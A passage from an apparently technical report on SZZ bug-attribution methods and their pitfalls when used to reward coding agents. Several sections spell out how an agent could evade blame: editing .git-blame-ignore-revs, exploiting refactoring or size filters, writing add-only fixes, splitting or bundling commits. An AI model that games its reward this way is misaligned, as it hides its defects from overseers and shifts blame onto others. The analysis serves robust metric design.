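An early tool, EpiceaUntangler, recorded edits as developers typed them and used clues such as the time between two edits. It reached a median accuracy of 91%, according to *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Classify Pull Request-Issue Alignments* (2026), but it works only if developers install the recorder. Flexeme needs only the code. It uses dependencies between changes and the names they share, and it reached 81%. Newer tools use language models. In ColaUntangle, from *LLM-Driven Collaborative Model for Untangling Commits via Explicit and Implicit Dependency Reasoning* (2025), one agent looks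 for dependencies in the code, another looks for changes related in meaning, and a third reviews their proposals.

Researchers often test tools for untangling commits on artificial tangles, made by merging several separate commits. *AtomicCommitBench* (Lin, Zhou and Li, 2026) uses real work sessions instead. It has 800 patches from 10 Python projects, each made by squashing two to eight consecutive commits by the same author, with no more than 48 hours between neighbouring commits. A coding agent receives the patch and the code from before the changes, but not the project's history, and has to divide the hunks into commits.

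Lin and colleagues scored each answer with the adjusted Rand index, which measures how often the agent and the original author agree on whether each pair of hunks belongs together, corrected for chance. A score of 1 means identical groupings, and 0 means no better than random. The tangled fix c3 has four hunks. Separating the loop from the three log messages would score 1, and grouping just one of the messages with the loop would score 0.

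| Method | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with Codex CLI | 0.46 |
| GLM-5 with Claude Code | 0.43 |
| One commit per file, no model | 0.34 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 with Claude Code | 0.31 |
| Kimi K2.5 with Claude Code | 0.29 |

Two of the four agents did worse than a rule that makes one commit for each file. That rule would separate c3 perfectly, because the loop and the log messages are in different files, but it would fail if both were in the same file. In 35% of the patches, at least one file contained hunks from different commits. Agents often lumped such hunks together, and tended to attach tests and helper code to the nearest edit instead of the change they supported.

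Artificial tangles were much easier to separate than real ones. Lin and colleagues ran a simple clustering method on both kinds and gave it the correct number of commits each time. It scored 0.33 higher on the artificial ones, probably because commits from separate sessions tend to involve different files and names. High scores on artificial tangles are therefore a poor guide to how well a tool would separate a real fix from the tidying committed with it.

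The scores in the table may also understate what agents can do, because a patch can be divided sensibly in more than one way. The groupings from GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 resembled each other (0.59) more than either resembled the developers'. Lin and colleagues also undid one commit at a time and checked which tests broke. On the 151 patches where this was possible, 92% of the failures under GPT-5.4's grouping came from undoing exactly one commit, about the same as for the developers' own commits. Newer models may do better.

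None of these scores shows whether untangling makes SZZ more accurate. *SZZBench* includes 17 scenarios with noise or unrelated edits in the fix, but Higo and colleagues give precision and recall only for the whole benchmark. The most direct evidence comes from *On Refining the SZZ Algorithm with Bug Discussion Data*, in which Rani, Petrulio and Bacchelli used a simpler method that drops whole files. They collected 12,472 bug reports from Mozilla, whose developers have recorded since 2019 which earlier work caused a bug. In 74% of the reports, somebody named at least one file. Their version of SZZ traces only the files in the fix that were named in the report.

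If the crash report for total() mentioned prices.py, this method would ignore checkout.py and blame only c1. On the Mozilla data, it raised precision and left recall almost unchanged, as expected, because removing irrelevant files prevents some commits from being wrongly blamed but doesn't identify any new bug-introducing commits. The method can't separate edits within a file, and it depends on people discussing the right files before anyone assigns blame.

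### A faulty line in a large commit

The commit that introduces a bug can be tangled too. Suppose agent A had written total() as part of a 300-line commit that also added a payment page and changed some settings. SZZ would still correctly trace the loop to c1. But SZZ identifies only the commit, so the label covers all 300 lines when only one was wrong. If a company trains the agent on that label, it penalizes the payment page and the settings as much as the loop.

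SZZ finds the faulty line while tracing a bug to a commit, so a tool could record that line and penalise only the part of the commit around it. This works only if the fix contains no unrelated edits. Otherwise, the tool would also point to lines that had nothing wrong with them.

In *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 453 agent-written patches that broke previously passing tests. The median patch changed seven files, added 265 lines and deleted 39. Their tool, RucTangle, splits a patch into smaller commits and then uses git bisect to find the one that broke the tests.

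Bisecting requires code that runs after every commit, but splitting changes by purpose alone doesn't guarantee that, because one commit might use a module that only a later commit adds. RucTangle applies its proposed commits one by one and checks that the project's tests still load after each. If they don't, it tries a different order, then uses a language model to regroup the changes, and as a last resort merges neighbouring commits. On a separate set of 131 patches, it always produced a history that ran at every step, with a median of eight commits. Between 21% and 37% of the histories from four other methods had at least one step that didn't run.

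Jiang and colleagues then asked other agents to repair the 453 broken patches. With RucTangle's commits and the bisection result, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded in 31.3% of attempts, up from 26.9% without them, and Nemotron succeeded in 36.0%, up from 30.8%. They tried four more models on a sample of 150 patches. Two improved, one stayed the same and GPT-6-Luna did slightly worse, with 73 successful repairs instead of 75.

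The experiment measures repairs, so it doesn't show how often the bisection found the right commit. It does suggest that smaller commits are more useful, because Nemotron's success rate on the sample fell from 34.9% to 31.8% when the researchers halved the number of commits by randomly merging neighbouring ones.

Even when a small commit is labeled correctly, its explanation can be wrong. In one patch, an agent had deleted code that added necessary line breaks to a help text. RucTangle isolated the deletion in its own commit but generated a message describing the line breaks as "redundant". In one attempt, Qwen3-Coder-Next found the deleted code and repeatedly proposed restoring it, but kept returning to the message and ran out of steps without changing anything.

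## How do formatting and refactoring commits take on blame for older bugs?

Git blame returns the last commit that changed a line, so a commit that only reformats or refactors code can take the blame for a bug that someone else wrote years earlier.

In the running example, author B's commit c2 left the faulty loop in total() alone. Suppose c2 had instead renamed the parameter n to size:

```
-def total(prices, n):
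+def total(prices, size):
     s = 0
-    for i in range(n + 1):
+    for i in range(size + 1):
```

The loop still reads one price too many, but SZZ now traces the fix to c2 and blames author B.

Author B could also have caused this by changing the file's indentation from four spaces to two, or by moving total() unchanged into a new file. Whether a method still traces the bug back to c1 depends on which edit B made.

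| Method | B renames n | B reindents the file | B moves the function to a new file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain git blame, as in B-SZZ | c2 | c2 | c2 |
| git blame with -w and -C | c2 | c1 | c1 |
| git blame, told to ignore c2 | c1 | c1 | c2 |
| AG-SZZ, MA-SZZ, L-SZZ, R-SZZ | c2 | c1 | c2 |
| RA-SZZ | c2 | c1 | c1 |
| Token-level tracing | c1 | c1 | c2 |

The table follows each method's published design, and implementations can differ. The RA-SZZ row also assumes the example is in Java. According to *AgenticSZZ* (2026), which introduces a version of SZZ run by AI agents, RA-SZZ works only on Java projects.

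### Looking past formatting

Reindentation is the easiest case. With -w, git blame ignores whitespace when comparing two versions of a line, so it skips c2 and returns c1.

Other formatting changes are harder to skip. Kim and colleagues give an example in which one developer writes "if (report == null) {" where the comparison should be "!=". A second developer moves the opening bracket to its own line, and a third fixes the comparison. The original SZZ blames the second developer. The -w option wouldn't help, because moving the bracket changes more than the line's whitespace. Splitting a long statement over two lines causes the same problem.

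Kim and colleagues built AG-SZZ to ignore such edits, and tested its filters on 301 fixes from the email program Columba and the Java tools in Eclipse. Ignoring comments and blank lines removed 14% to 20% of the changes the original SZZ blamed, and ignoring formatting removed 18% to 25%. Leaving out fixes that touched unusually many files, where most of the edits were renamed methods or parameters, removed 7% to 16%. Together, the automatic steps removed 36% to 48%.

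Kim and colleagues call these removals false positives, but they calculated them by treating their own filtered output as correct. The percentages show how much the filters changed SZZ's results, but are little evidence of how many of the new results were right.

The annotation graph contributed much less than the filters, changing only 3% to 6% of the results. *SZZ Unleashed* (2019) calls the graph imprecise because it can link a line to the wrong line in the previous revision. Williams and Spacco replaced the graph with a method that pairs lines by how much their text differs.

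Whitespace filters also assume that whitespace doesn't affect the program, which is false in Python. Suppose the loop in total() is correct and author B indents the last line by four more spaces:

```
     for i in range(n):
         s += prices[i]
-    return s
+        return s
```

The function now returns after the first price. If a fix removes the extra spaces, `git blame -w` ignores B's edit and reports c1, so agent A is blamed for B's bug. A tool that also ignores formatting changes in the fix finds no lines to trace.

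### Moved lines and ignored commits

Git has separate options for moved code. -M follows lines that moved within a file, and -C also looks in other files that the same commit changed. By default, Git requires a match of about 20 letters and digits for -M and 40 for -C, to avoid linking short lines that are alike by chance. The whole of total() has 45 letters and digits, just enough for -C to trace it back to c1.

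Neither option handles a rename, but since 2019 git blame has accepted a list of commits to ignore. It assigns the lines those commits changed to whichever earlier commit last changed them. Projects mostly use the list for mass reformatting and usually keep it in a file called .git-blame-ignore-revs. If the list included c2, blame for the renamed loop would pass to c1. The list wouldn't help if c2 had moved the function to a new file, because the new file has no earlier version to search.

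This option exempts a whole commit, whatever it contains. The list is normally a file in the repository, so an agent with permission to edit it could add its own commits. Agent A would gain nothing by listing c1, which created the faulty line. But if A had introduced a bug by editing somebody else's line, listing that commit would pass the blame to the line's previous author. An SZZ tool that respects the list therefore needs a copy that the agent can't change.

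### Recognising refactorings automatically

Kim and colleagues had two people read every block of changes in the fixes they studied. The most common edit that repaired nothing was a renamed variable, as when one developer corrected the spelling of "remaingFiles". Kim and colleagues thought such renames would be hard to detect automatically without a deeper analysis of the program.

RA-SZZ tries to detect some refactorings with RefDiff, which compares the structure of each file before and after a change. For each refactoring, it stores the type, the file's path, and the first and last lines affected. It skips any line of a fix inside that range, and uses a line's earlier text or path to trace the line back beyond older refactorings.

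For one bug in the database HBase, MA-SZZ blamed a commit that renamed the class HStore to Store. RA-SZZ went back another 96 revisions to a commit that moved the class, then another 16 to the commit it finally blamed. Campos Neto and colleagues present this as a success but give no evidence that the last commit introduced the bug. The traced line only declares the class, so it is unlikely to contain a bug.

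One study measured how much refactoring affects SZZ by running RefDiff on 64,855 bug-fixing changes from ten Apache projects and on the changes that MA-SZZ blamed for the bugs.

| Lines examined | Total | Marked as refactoring |
|---|---|---|
| Lines that fixes deleted or modified | 557,218 | 19.9% |
| Lines that MA-SZZ blamed | 468,840 | 6.5% |

RA-SZZ blamed 20.8% fewer lines than MA-SZZ. Most of that reduction probably comes from refactored lines in the fixes, which RA-SZZ drops. It traces refactored lines in the history to another commit instead. HBase supplies about half of the lines in each row. Without it, the shares are 17.8% and 8.0%.

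The 19.9% is much higher than the 3.7% of production lines that Herbold and colleagues' volunteers labelled as refactoring. The studies count different lines, since the volunteers also labelled added ones, but RefDiff's ranges may also be too wide for this purpose. If a fix moves a method and repairs one line inside it, and the recorded range covers the whole method, RA-SZZ discards the repaired line, which is the best clue to where the bug came from.

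RA-SZZ also misses many equivalent changes, which are edits that preserve behaviour. RefDiff doesn't recognise a renamed variable, so RA-SZZ stops at c2 in the first version of the example. Even among the 12,333 refactored lines it reached in the history, it could trace only 41% further back. Campos Neto and colleagues read a random sample of 365 of the remaining 7,275 lines and judged that 47.95% came from equivalent changes that RA-SZZ should have traced past. The most common obstacle was several refactorings on the same line.

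The 7,275 lines are only about 2% of RA-SZZ's output, and RefDiff had already marked all of them as refactorings, so this doesn't mean RA-SZZ is wrong about half the time. We also can't tell from this sample how many refactorings RefDiff missed entirely.

### Why does RA-SZZ score badly?

Tests against developers' own labels don't support Campos Neto and colleagues' assumption that RA-SZZ was more accurate than MA-SZZ because it handles refactorings. In 2021, Rosa and colleagues tested RA-SZZ*, a successor that uses the detector RefactoringMiner, on 80 Java fixes and found a precision of 0.35 and a recall of 0.45. In their 2023 study, which used 81 Java fixes, precision was 0.22 and recall was 0.49.

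The small samples make these scores unstable. Nearly every fix in the data has one bug-introducing commit, so the scores imply that RA-SZZ* blamed roughly 100 commits in the first test and 180 in the second, with 35 to 40 correct each time. A few fixes with many candidate commits could explain the difference. The other variants' headline scores come from more than 1,000 fixes in eight languages, so comparing them with these scores isn't fair.

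The 2021 study also compared nine SZZ implementations on the same Java fixes. Together, they found 56 of the bug-introducing commits. RA-SZZ*, which follows code back through refactorings, found about 36 of the 56, but none that all the other implementations missed.

Pokropiński, Gąsiorek and colleagues (2022), in *SZZ Unleashed-RA-C*, also found little benefit. They added RefactoringMiner to the tool SZZ Unleashed and compared its answers with known bug-introducing commits. In three Java projects, the number of answers fell from 599 to 589 and the number of correct ones stayed at 92. (They tested a fourth project, Mockito, but its baseline seems to come from a different run. The published figures show a filter for comments more than doubling the number of answers, when a filter should only reduce it.)

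Their test contained fewer refactorings to detect than usual, because the people who built the underlying bug collection had already removed refactorings from the fixes by hand. The small gain therefore mostly reflects refactorings in the older history, and doesn't show how much RefactoringMiner would help on fixes that still contain refactorings.

Newer tools try to learn which of the lines deleted by a fix caused the bug. In *Confident Learning-based Network for Detecting Bug-Inducing Commits on SZZ with Noisy Labels*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a model to rank those lines by how likely each is to be the cause. On 675 Java bugs, tracing the top-ranked line found 83% of the bug-introducing commits. Ranking can filter out refactoring in the fix, but even if the model ranked the renamed loop first, tracing it would still lead to c2, the last commit to edit that line.

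### Tracing tokens instead of lines

Token-level tracing can trace code back past the rename without detecting the refactoring. The tool cregit runs git blame on each token instead of each line. In the renamed example, the fix changes "range(size + 1)" to "range(size)", deleting only the plus sign and the 1. Author B never changed those tokens, so cregit traces both to c1.

In *cregit*, German, Adams and Stewart (2019) compared blame by token with blame by line in five large open-source systems. Blame by token found the commit that introduced a token with 94.5% to 99.2% accuracy, compared with 75% to 91% for blame by line. These figures describe the origin of tokens, which is easier to establish than the origin of bugs. But token-level tracing also passed six of the nine *SZZBench* scenarios in which someone refactors, moves or renames code after the bug appears, while no other configuration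 that Higo and colleagues tested passed more than three.

Tracking blame by token helps only if the later edit doesn't change the faulty token. Suppose agent A had used the wrong variable, m, in the loop, and author B had renamed m to count. A fix that replaces "count" with "n" deletes the token that B wrote, so blame falls on B again.

Token-level tracing also fails when a fix only inserts tokens, as in the "return !locked" example. If agent A had written range(n) where the program needed range(n + 1), token-level tracing would return no commit, while line-level tracing would correctly blame c1 if nobody had edited the line since. In *SZZBench*, the token-level version returned no commit in 63 of the 279 scenarios, compared with 18 for the line-level version of the same algorithm.

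How much this matters depends on how developers fix bugs. *An Empirical Study of Token-based Micro Commits* (2024) found that very small commits in four open-source projects mainly replaced a single name or literal value. A token-level method can trace the replaced token to an earlier commit, but it has nothing to trace when the bug is a missing check or condition. An agent trained on token-level blame would therefore face little penalty for leaving these out.

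### When the refactoring is to blame

Every refactoring filter relies on the assumption that refactorings rarely introduce bugs. Campos Neto and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 1% of attempted refactorings were defective. Di Penta, Bavota and Zampetti (2020), in *On the Relationship between Refactoring Actions and Bugs*, looked for bugs introduced by refactoring in the histories of 103 Java projects. They used RefactoringMiner to find the refactorings and their own version of SZZ, with `git blame -w`, to trace later fixes back to the commits blamed for the bugs.

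The share of commits blamed through a refactored line varied widely by type.

| Refactoring in the commit | Commits | Share that SZZ blamed |
|---|---|---|
| Extract a subclass | 910 | 25% |
| Extract a class | 4,629 | 21% |
| Extract a method | 27,371 | 13% |
| Rename a variable | 23,327 | 10% |
| Rename a method | 20,938 | 9% |
| Move a class | 6,345 | 6% |

Extracting a class moves part of an existing class into a new one and often requires changes to the surrounding code. A rename is simpler, and development tools can do it automatically, so the lower rates for renames are plausible. But SZZ produced all of these figures and could have blamed many of the commits for older bugs.

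Di Penta and colleagues checked this by hand in a sample of 384 cases where a fix changed lines that the blamed commit had refactored. Two people judged each case independently. They disagreed on 30% of the cases and settled those by discussion.

| Finding | Cases | Effect of looking past the refactoring |
|---|---|---|
| The refactoring led to the fix | 147 (38%) | The guilty commit escapes blame |
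| Another edit in the same commit introduced the bug | 74 (19%) | The guilty commit escapes if the filter exempts all of it |
| The bug was older than the commit | 68 (18%) | Blame can move to the right commit |
| The commit or fix was tangled, and the refactoring was an unlikely cause | 95 (25%) | Unclear |

A filter that exempted all of these commits would correctly exclude the commit in 68 cases, but in 221 others it would exclude a commit that had introduced the bug. A filter that exempted only the refactored lines would do better, because it could still trace the other edits responsible in 74 of those 221 cases. But it would miss the remaining 147, where the refactoring itself introduced the bug.

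The count of 147 may be too high. In about 20% of those cases, the researchers found no specific bug in the refactored code, only a chain of further changes that ended in the fix. In another 9%, the fix undid the refactoring. That leaves about 104 cases with a bug in the refactored code, which is still more than the 68 in which the bug was older.

These results can be consistent with the claim that few refactorings are defective. In three of the projects, SZZ blamed about 6% of the commits that contained a refactoring (527 of 8,643) because of lines they had refactored. If 38% of those did introduce the bug, as in the sample, only about 2% of refactoring commits introduced a bug through the refactoring. But a filter acts on refactorings whose lines somebody later changed to fix a bug, and those are much more likely to be at fault than a random refactoring.

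In a project called snake, for example, a developer simplified an if condition and accidentally dropped an else branch. The developer who restored the branch identified that refactoring as the source of the bug. A rule that exempted commits intended as refactorings would have missed the commit that introduced this bug.

An agent could use a rule that exempts refactoring to avoid blame for its own bugs. Suppose total() originally contained the correct range(n), and agent A moved it to another file while changing the loop to range(n + 1). If the tool treats the whole commit as a move, it blames A's bug on whoever wrote the original function. But without any exemption, author B gets blamed for A's bug after only renaming something on that line, and learns to avoid editing old code.

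A narrower rule would check the edit to each line. To test whether c2 only renamed n, a tool could apply the rename to the old line and compare the result with the new one. The old range(n + 1) becomes range(size + 1), which matches, so the tool can continue back to c1. If c2 had also introduced the "+ 1", the old range(n) would become range(size), which doesn't match the new range(size + 1), so c2 would keep the blame.

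This check still can't detect a bug that the rename itself causes. In Python, a caller can pass an argument by name, as in total(prices, n=3), and that call crashes once c2 renames n to size. If the maintainer fixes the crash by restoring the old name, the tool traces the deleted lines to c2, which did introduce the bug, but then classifies c2 as a pure rename and wrongly moves the blame to c1.

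## What happens when a faulty change or its fix is split across commits?

Developers often spread one task over several commits. In *The Impact of Task Granularity on Co-evolution Analyses*, Miura, McIntosh and colleagues grouped the commits of 14 Apache projects by the issue number in their messages. The share of tasks that took two or more commits ranged from 5% in Hive to 62% in Cayenne, with a median of 29%. SZZ does not group commits by task, so its results can depend on how developers divided the work.

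### A bug that takes two commits

Suppose agent A adds coupons to the checkout page in commit d1, and author B adds store credit to the same line in d2:

```
d1 (agent A)    pay = total(prices, n) - coupon
d2 (author B)   pay = total(prices, n) - coupon - credit
```

The shop never accepts a coupon or a credit worth more than the order, so either deduction is safe on its own. Together they can exceed the order and make the payment negative. The maintainer fixes this by changing the line to `pay = max(0, total(prices, n) - coupon - credit)`. Git blame shows that B last changed the old line, so SZZ blames d2 alone.

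Whether that is a mistake depends on the definition. The perfect-test model of Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues would identify only d2, while the answer keys that Higo and colleagues wrote for *SZZBench* would list both commits. Either way, whom SZZ penalizes depends on the order of the commits. If B had added the credit first, SZZ would have blamed agent A.

Token-level tracing doesn't help here, because the fix only inserts tokens. It works when the fix replaces a token from each commit, as in the *SZZBench* scenario with two faulty halves of one condition. The benchmark has 46 scenarios that none of its naive baselines can pass, all requiring two or three commits in the answer. The token-level version passes 11 of them, and no configuration passes any of the other 35.

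Bugs with more than one source may be uncommon. In the Mozilla data used in *SZZ in the Time of Pull Requests*, developers named more than one source for only 121 of 5,348 bugs. That could be an undercount, since a developer who has found one cause has little reason to look for a second.

### A fix made in stages

The loop in total() reads one price too many, which crashes the program if the list holds exactly n prices and gives a wrong sum if it holds more. Suppose the maintainer's first repair, c3, stops only the crash, and a second commit, c4, corrects the sum a week later:

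```
c1 (agent A)      for i in range(n + 1):
c3 (maintainer)   for i in range(min(n + 1, len(prices))):
c4 (maintainer)   for i in range(min(n, len(prices))):
```

Here c3 is both a partial fix and the last commit to touch the line before c4. If SZZ starts from c4, it blames the maintainer for agent A's bug. The result depends on which fixes SZZ receives and whether it uses the issue-date filter, which drops candidates newer than the bug report.

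| Fixes given to SZZ | Blamed without the date filter | Blamed with the date filter |
|---|---|---|
| c3 only | c1 | c1 |
| c4 only | c3 | No commit |
| c3 and c4 | c1 and c3 | c1 |

With both fixes and the filter, SZZ gets this bug right. The filter fails when the partial fix introduces a new bug. Rezk, Kamei and McIntosh describe a case from Apache Pig in *The Ghost Commit Problem When Identifying Fix-Inducing Changes*. The bug was reported on 3 September, and a developer committed a first fix on 19 September. Four days later, a commenter on the report pointed out that this fix could cause a crash, and a commit on 25 September corrected the fix. Both commits carried the same issue number, so the filter dropped the first fix for being later than the 3 September report, although it had introduced the crash.

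The 2005 version of SZZ would have kept that commit because it exempted suspects that were themselves fixes. But the same exemption would keep c3 in the example above, where the maintainer only left an old mistake in place, and dates and issue numbers aren't enough to tell the two cases apart.

Rezk and colleagues cite research on three systems in which 22% to 33% of resolved bugs needed more than one attempt to fix. Developers also sometimes name a failed fix as the source of a bug, as they did in 11 of the 383 Linux fixes that Lyu and colleagues checked.

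For a coding agent, this makes repairing other people's bugs risky, because an incomplete repair can bring it the original author's penalty.

### Fixes that only add lines

The maintainer could also have corrected total() without deleting anything:

```
 def total(prices, n):
+    n = n - 1
     s = 0
     for i in range(n + 1):
```

This is clumsy, but it works, and SZZ blames nobody. An agent that repairs its own bugs could make a habit of such fixes.

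Rezk and colleagues call commits that SZZ cannot connect to a bug or its fix "ghost commits". They measured three kinds in 14 Apache projects.

| Ghost commit | Why SZZ misses the connection | Range across projects | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fix that only adds lines | It has no deleted line to trace | 5.66% to 11.72% of fixes | 7.64% |
| A commit that only deletes lines | It leaves no line for git blame to find later | 1.05% to 4.60% of all commits | 2.68% |
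| A fix whose candidates all fail the filters | SZZ finds candidates and then discards them | 0.35% to 14.49% of fixes | 5.46% |

*SZZ in the Time of Pull Requests* adds the three medians and reports that 15.78% of all modifications are ghost commits. That sum isn't meaningful, because two of the medians are shares of fixes and the third is a share of all commits, most of which introduced no bug. The Linux data suggest that deletion-only commits rarely introduce bugs. They make up 5.3% of the kernel's commits but only 0.7% of those that developers named as bug-introducing.

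Rezk and colleagues read 142 add-only fixes from the messaging program ActiveMQ. About 46% added a check, such as a test for a missing value, and 45% added functionality to an existing class (some did both). The bug is often an omission, so no line in the old code is wrong by itself.

A tool can still trace something other than a deleted line. A variant called A-SZZ traces all the code in the block around the addition. Rezk and colleagues instead traced where the data used by the added code comes from. In one ActiveMQ fix, a developer added a check on a variable called reconnectTask at line 148. Their method found that the program sets this variable at line 129 and ran SZZ on that line. By their judgement, 75% of the commits found this way could have contributed to the bug, compared with 36% for the surrounding block. They counted a commit as correct unless it clearly could not have contributed,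 so both figures are generous.

In `total()`, both methods would correctly find c1, because agent A wrote the whole function. They tend to differ when several people have edited the function. Rosa and colleagues also found that tracing the variables used in added lines improved SZZ. Another tool, LLM4SZZ, traces either the whole function or two lines on each side of the change, according to *AgenticSZZ*.

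### Candidates lost to filters

For the third kind of ghost commit, Rezk and colleagues recorded which filter removed a fix's last remaining candidate. In the median project, the date filter was responsible for 35% of these losses, more than any other filter. The totals look different. Added up over the 14 projects, their counts give 2,047 fixes that lost every candidate:

| Filter | Fixes that lost their last candidate |
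|---|---|
| Size (more than 100 files or 10,000 lines) | 1,112 |
| Issue date | 634 |
| Whitespace | 278 |
| Comments | 23 |

Two projects, Hive and Ambari, account for 962 of the 1,112 fixes lost to the size filter. Researchers use this filter because very large commits are often routine maintenance, such as a change of coding style. If an agent had a defect-based reward, the filter would give it a reason to bundle its work into huge commits, which SZZ would ignore.

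A refactoring filter can shift blame to the wrong person instead of dropping it. In Mozilla's bug 1668755, the commit that introduced the bug changed more than 150 lines of a file. The AG-SZZ implementation in *SZZ in the Time of Pull Requests* misclassified that commit as a refactoring because of its size, traced the code further back, and blamed the commit that created the file.

### Blaming the whole pull request

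If agent A writes total() in one commit and renames its parameter in the next, SZZ blames the second commit. When both commits belong to the same pull request, a method that blames pull requests still identifies the right one. The agent therefore can't shift blame by changing how it splits its work into commits within a pull request.

*SZZ in the Time of Pull Requests* tests this approach on commit sets, which are groups of commits that developers submit together for one task. The researchers ran SZZ on every commit in each bug-fixing set, then blamed every set that contained a candidate bug-introducing commit. They used the Mozilla bugs and 145 of the GitHub fixes that Rosa and colleagues had collected.

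| Fixes tested | B-SZZ recall | B-SZZ precision | R-SZZ recall | R-SZZ precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,348 from Mozilla | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 1,586 from Mozilla with one commit on each side | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 145 from GitHub pull requests | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

(The paper prints 0.35 for the last precision, but its counts, 68 correct sets out of 247, give 0.28.)

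Recall is about the same in the first two rows, but B-SZZ's precision falls from 0.58 to 0.19 when the sets can contain several commits. In that case, B-SZZ blamed 13,323 sets for the 5,348 bugs, and 10,741 of those sets were wrong. Larger fixes contain more unrelated edits, which lead SZZ to blame other people's work. Single-commit tasks are probably simpler in other ways too, so the number of commits may not explain the whole difference.

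Removing the unhelpful commits from each fix would recover much of the lost precision. When the researchers used the known answers to discard every commit in the GitHub fixes that led R-SZZ to a wrong set, its F1 rose to 0.64. A classifier that had to recognise such commits without the answers reached only 0.41.

Grouping also can't connect a fix to faulty work in other files. For 1,174 of the Mozilla bugs (22%), no version of SZZ could have found the source, nearly always because the fix and the faulty work had no file in common. Excluding these bugs raises B-SZZ's recall on Mozilla from 0.49 to 0.63. *AgentSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that git blame cannot reach nearly a quarter of bug-introducing commits.

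Many projects lack the necessary pull request records. The researchers had to discard 1,680 of the 1,930 GitHub fixes because the fix or the bug-introducing commit didn't belong to a pull request. Pull requests can also help with the earlier step of linking bug reports to fixes. Bludau and Pretschner (2022) used them this way in *PR-SZZ* and identified about 18% more bug-fixing commits, according to Rani and colleagues. That gives SZZ more bugs to trace but doesn't change which commits it can reach from each fix.

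### Using work items to find the culprit

A work item is a group of commits that serve one task, whether or not anyone submitted them together. *WIA-SZZ* (Perez-Rosero, Dyer and colleagues, 2024) treats a bug-introducing commit and its fix as parts of the same work item, and starts from the fix to find the commit that introduced the bug. The method blames one commit rather than the whole work item.

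WIA-SZZ lists the methods (functions) that the fix changed, then searches backwards for commits that changed at least 70% of them. If the fix changed three methods, a commit that changed two of them doesn't qualify, because that is only 67%. WIA-SZZ blames the newest qualifying commit from before the bug report. If there is none, it falls back on an ordinary version of SZZ.

This approach can handle fixes that only add lines. If the maintainer repairs total() by adding "n = n - 1", the fix changes one method, and c1 was the last commit to change that method before the fix. In the test data, 71 fixes only added or only deleted lines. The new rule applied to 35 of them and found the right commit for 23.

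Across the 818 fixes tested, all from the GitHub data, F1 rose from 0.50 to 0.52 when WIA-SZZ fell back on B-SZZ, from 0.62 to 0.64 with R-SZZ, and from 0.48 to 0.57 with L-SZZ.

These gains depend on knowing when someone reported the bug. Only 91 of the fixes had a real report date. For the other 727, Perez-Rosero and colleagues placed an artificial date 93% of the way from the true bug-introducing commit to the fix, so the date contained information about the answer. Without any dates, WIA-SZZ often blamed a partial fix, and its F1 with R-SZZ fell from 0.64 to 0.21. On real dates, the new rule applied to 43 of the 91 fixes and had an F1 of 0.74, which is more encouraging, though the sample is small.

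Working with whole methods also makes blame easier to shift. Under WIA-SZZ, blame for the bug in total() shifts to author B if B changes any line of the function before the bug is reported, even one unrelated to the loop, whereas under git blame it shifts only if B changes the faulty line.

### One bug, several rates

Splitting can change an author's defect rate even when SZZ blames the right commit every time. Suppose agent A writes five functions for a task, and only total() has a bug. If A puts all five in one commit, SZZ blames 100% of A's commits. If A commits the same code one function at a time, SZZ blames 20% of them.

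| How A submits the same code | Blamed commits | Blamed pull requests | Bugs charged to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| One commit in one pull request | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 |
| Five commits in one pull request | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 |
| Five commits in five pull requests | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 |

If the agent can choose how many pull requests to open, splitting its work can change the rate per pull request. Some projects squash each pull request into one commit on the main branch, in which case the second row has the same rates as the first.

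A penalty for each blamed commit has the opposite effect from a penalty on the share of blamed commits, because it gives the agent a reason to bundle its work. If each of the five functions contained a bug, A would have one blamed commit after submitting them together and five after submitting them separately, although the number of bugs would be the same.

Counting bugs is therefore the most stable of the three measures, but it requires knowing which fixes belong to the same bug. If agent A had written both c1 and the partial fix c3, SZZ without the date filter would blame A twice for one mistake, once for each fix. Grouping fixes by issue number would prevent that, but in the Apache Pig case it would count two bugs as one, because the developers fixed the second bug under the first bug's number.

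Grouping commits by time works poorly. Miura and colleagues found that 64% of the multi-commit tasks they studied had at least an hour between commits. In half of the projects, the usual five-minute window would have failed to group at least 83% of the related commits. Depending on the project, 8% to 41% of multi-commit tasks involved more than one developer, so a penalty for the whole task would still need a rule for dividing the penalty among them.

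## What would a reward based on blamed defects teach a coding agent?

An agent with a defect-based reward can lower its penalty by causing fewer bugs, making its bugs harder to trace, or avoiding edits that would get it blamed for other people's bugs. A small model shows how much each of these lowers the penalty.

### The expected penalty for one change

Let p be the chance that a change causes a bug that somebody later fixes, and q the chance that SZZ then traces the bug to the agent. Let f be the expected number of bugs per change that SZZ wrongly blames on the agent, and k the penalty per blamed bug. The expected penalty for one change is k(pq + f).

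The table uses k = 5 and f = 0. All the numbers are illustrative, although 0.69 is also the recall of B-SZZ on the GitHub fixes.

| Agent | p | q | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.345 |
| Half as many bugs | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.1725 |
| Same number of bugs, half as traceable | 0.10 | 0.345 | 0.1725 |
| Twice as many bugs, much less traceable | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

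Halving q reduces the penalty as much as halving p. The agent in the last row causes twice as many bugs as at the starting point, but its penalty is 42% lower.

An agent's coding habits can change p and q together. On the Linux fixes collected by Lyu and colleagues, q is about 0.58 for B-SZZ, or 0.70 if add-only fixes are excluded. If an agent left out so many checks that half of its bugs needed add-only fixes, q would fall to 0.35. At p = 0.10, its penalty would drop from 0.29 to 0.175 even though its code had not improved.

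Setting f to zero favors SZZ. B-SZZ's precision of 0.39 means about 1.6 wrong charges for every correct one. If the wrong charges fell evenly on all changes, f would be about 0.108 and the penalty at the starting point would rise from 0.345 to 0.885. Most of that penalty would be unrelated to the agent's own bugs, so halving them would lower the total by only about a fifth.

### Who pays for each commit pattern

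The next table shows how four rules divide blame among the candidates that plain git blame returns. In every row, agent A caused the bug, either alone or with author B, and developer C had no part in it.

| Pattern | All candidates pay in full | Latest pays (as in R-SZZ) | Largest pays (as in L-SZZ) | Candidates share equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
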